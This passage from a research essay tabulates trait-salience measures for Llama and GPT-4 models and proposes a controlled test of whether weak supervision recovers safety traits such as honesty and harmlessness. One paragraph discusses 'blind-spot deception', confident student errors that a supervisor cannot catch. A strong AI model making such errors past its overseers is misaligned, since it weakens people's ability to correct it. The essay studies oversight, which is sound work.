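| Justice and duties | Llama 3.1 8B | – | about 58% | – | about 80% | – | – |
| Mathematical correctness | Llama 3.1 8B | – | 48% | 67% | 77% | – | – |
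| Utilitarian judgement | Llama 3.1 8B | – | 52% | – | 60% | – | – |
| Justice and duties | Llama 3.1 70B | – | below 80% | – | 94% | – | – |
| Truthfulness | Llama 3.1 70B | – | 60% | 63% | 91% | – | – |
| Utilitarian judgement | Llama 3.1 70B | – | 76% | – | 82% | – | – |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Llama 3.1 70B | – | 50% | 53% | 68% | – | – |
| Chess moves | GPT-4 family | – | – | – | – | – | near 0 to over 40% |
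| Human preferences | GPT-4 family | – | – | – | – | – | about 10% |
| Helpfulness | Llama assistants | – | – | – | – | – | 32 to 99% |
| Harmlessness | Llama assistants | – | – | – | – | – | 56 to 146% |

The order depends on the measure, even within one model. In the 8-billion-parameter model, mathematics ranks last by zero-shot accuracy but above utilitarian judgement with ICM. Part of its low zero-shot score came from the prompt, since adding examples with random labels raised it by about 10 points. In the 70-billion-parameter model, utilitarian judgement scores 16 points above truthfulness zero-shot but 9 points below it with ICM.

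No row has both a PGR and another measure, so the table can't show whether the traits that look salient beforehand are the ones that weak labels recover. The table also has no row for honesty in the strict sense. The closest is truthfulness, whose ICM score partly depends on a consistency rule that used gold labels.

### A fair test

A better comparison would use one base model as the student and a smaller model from the same family as the supervisor. Researchers could repeat the comparison with a model whose pretraining data ended before late 2022 to see how much assistant transcripts matter.

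Researchers should test every trait in the same format, such as a pair of replies and the claim that reply A is more honest, or more correct, than reply B. Ideally, they would use the same replies for several traits. For example, each reply to a mathematics problem could give a right or wrong answer and also say truthfully or falsely whether the model had checked its work. If researchers varied the two properties independently, they could test correctness and honesty on the same texts, so topic, length and writing style would not differ between the tests. Harmlessness would need other prompts, because few mathematics problems could lead to harmful replies.

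Next, researchers would match the difficulty of the traits. Several people should label each pair, and researchers should drop the pairs on which the labelers disagree, as in the ETHICS dataset. They could then choose pairs so that, for every trait, the supervisor scores about 70% and the gold-trained student about 90%. With a 20-point gap, small measurement errors would no longer dominate PGR. Researchers should also balance the length of the preferred replies and check that a very small model can't do well using some other surface pattern.

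Before any weak training, they would apply all four measures to each trait:

- the surplus codelength of a linear probe, using the best layer for each trait
- the difference between few-shot accuracy with gold labels and with random labels
- how well label-free methods recover the trait from several datasets with different competing features
- the prominence of the matching SAE features, averaged over several dictionaries

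Researchers would first publish the four rankings, then train the student model on a weaker supervisor's labels and see which ranking best predicted the results. The supervisor's mistakes also need to be comparable across traits, because Burns and colleagues found that students generalize better when errors are harder to imitate. Researchers could run the test twice, once with the supervisor's own labels and once with artificial errors that follow the same rule at the same rate for every trait.

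Two traits could differ in how easily a supervisor can catch the student's errors, even if their accuracy gives them the same PGR. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the share of the student's errors in which the student is confident and its supervisor is unsure. The paper calls this blind-spot deception, although it requires no intent to deceive. A supervisor would have more trouble catching errors on the trait with more of these confident mistakes, which matters for safety. Across four training methods and two preference datasets, blind-spot deception was most strongly associated with how much the student's confidence scores varied. Researchers should also train an assistant on each set of labels and test whether it acts on the trait.

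The test would need several traits of each kind. With two safety traits and two capability traits, both safety traits would rank above both capability traits by chance one time in six. The chance of such a complete separation falls to one in 20 with three of each and one in 252 with five of each. The ETHICS results are a good reason to use five, since everyday morality and utilitarian judgement differed by 26 points in the same model.
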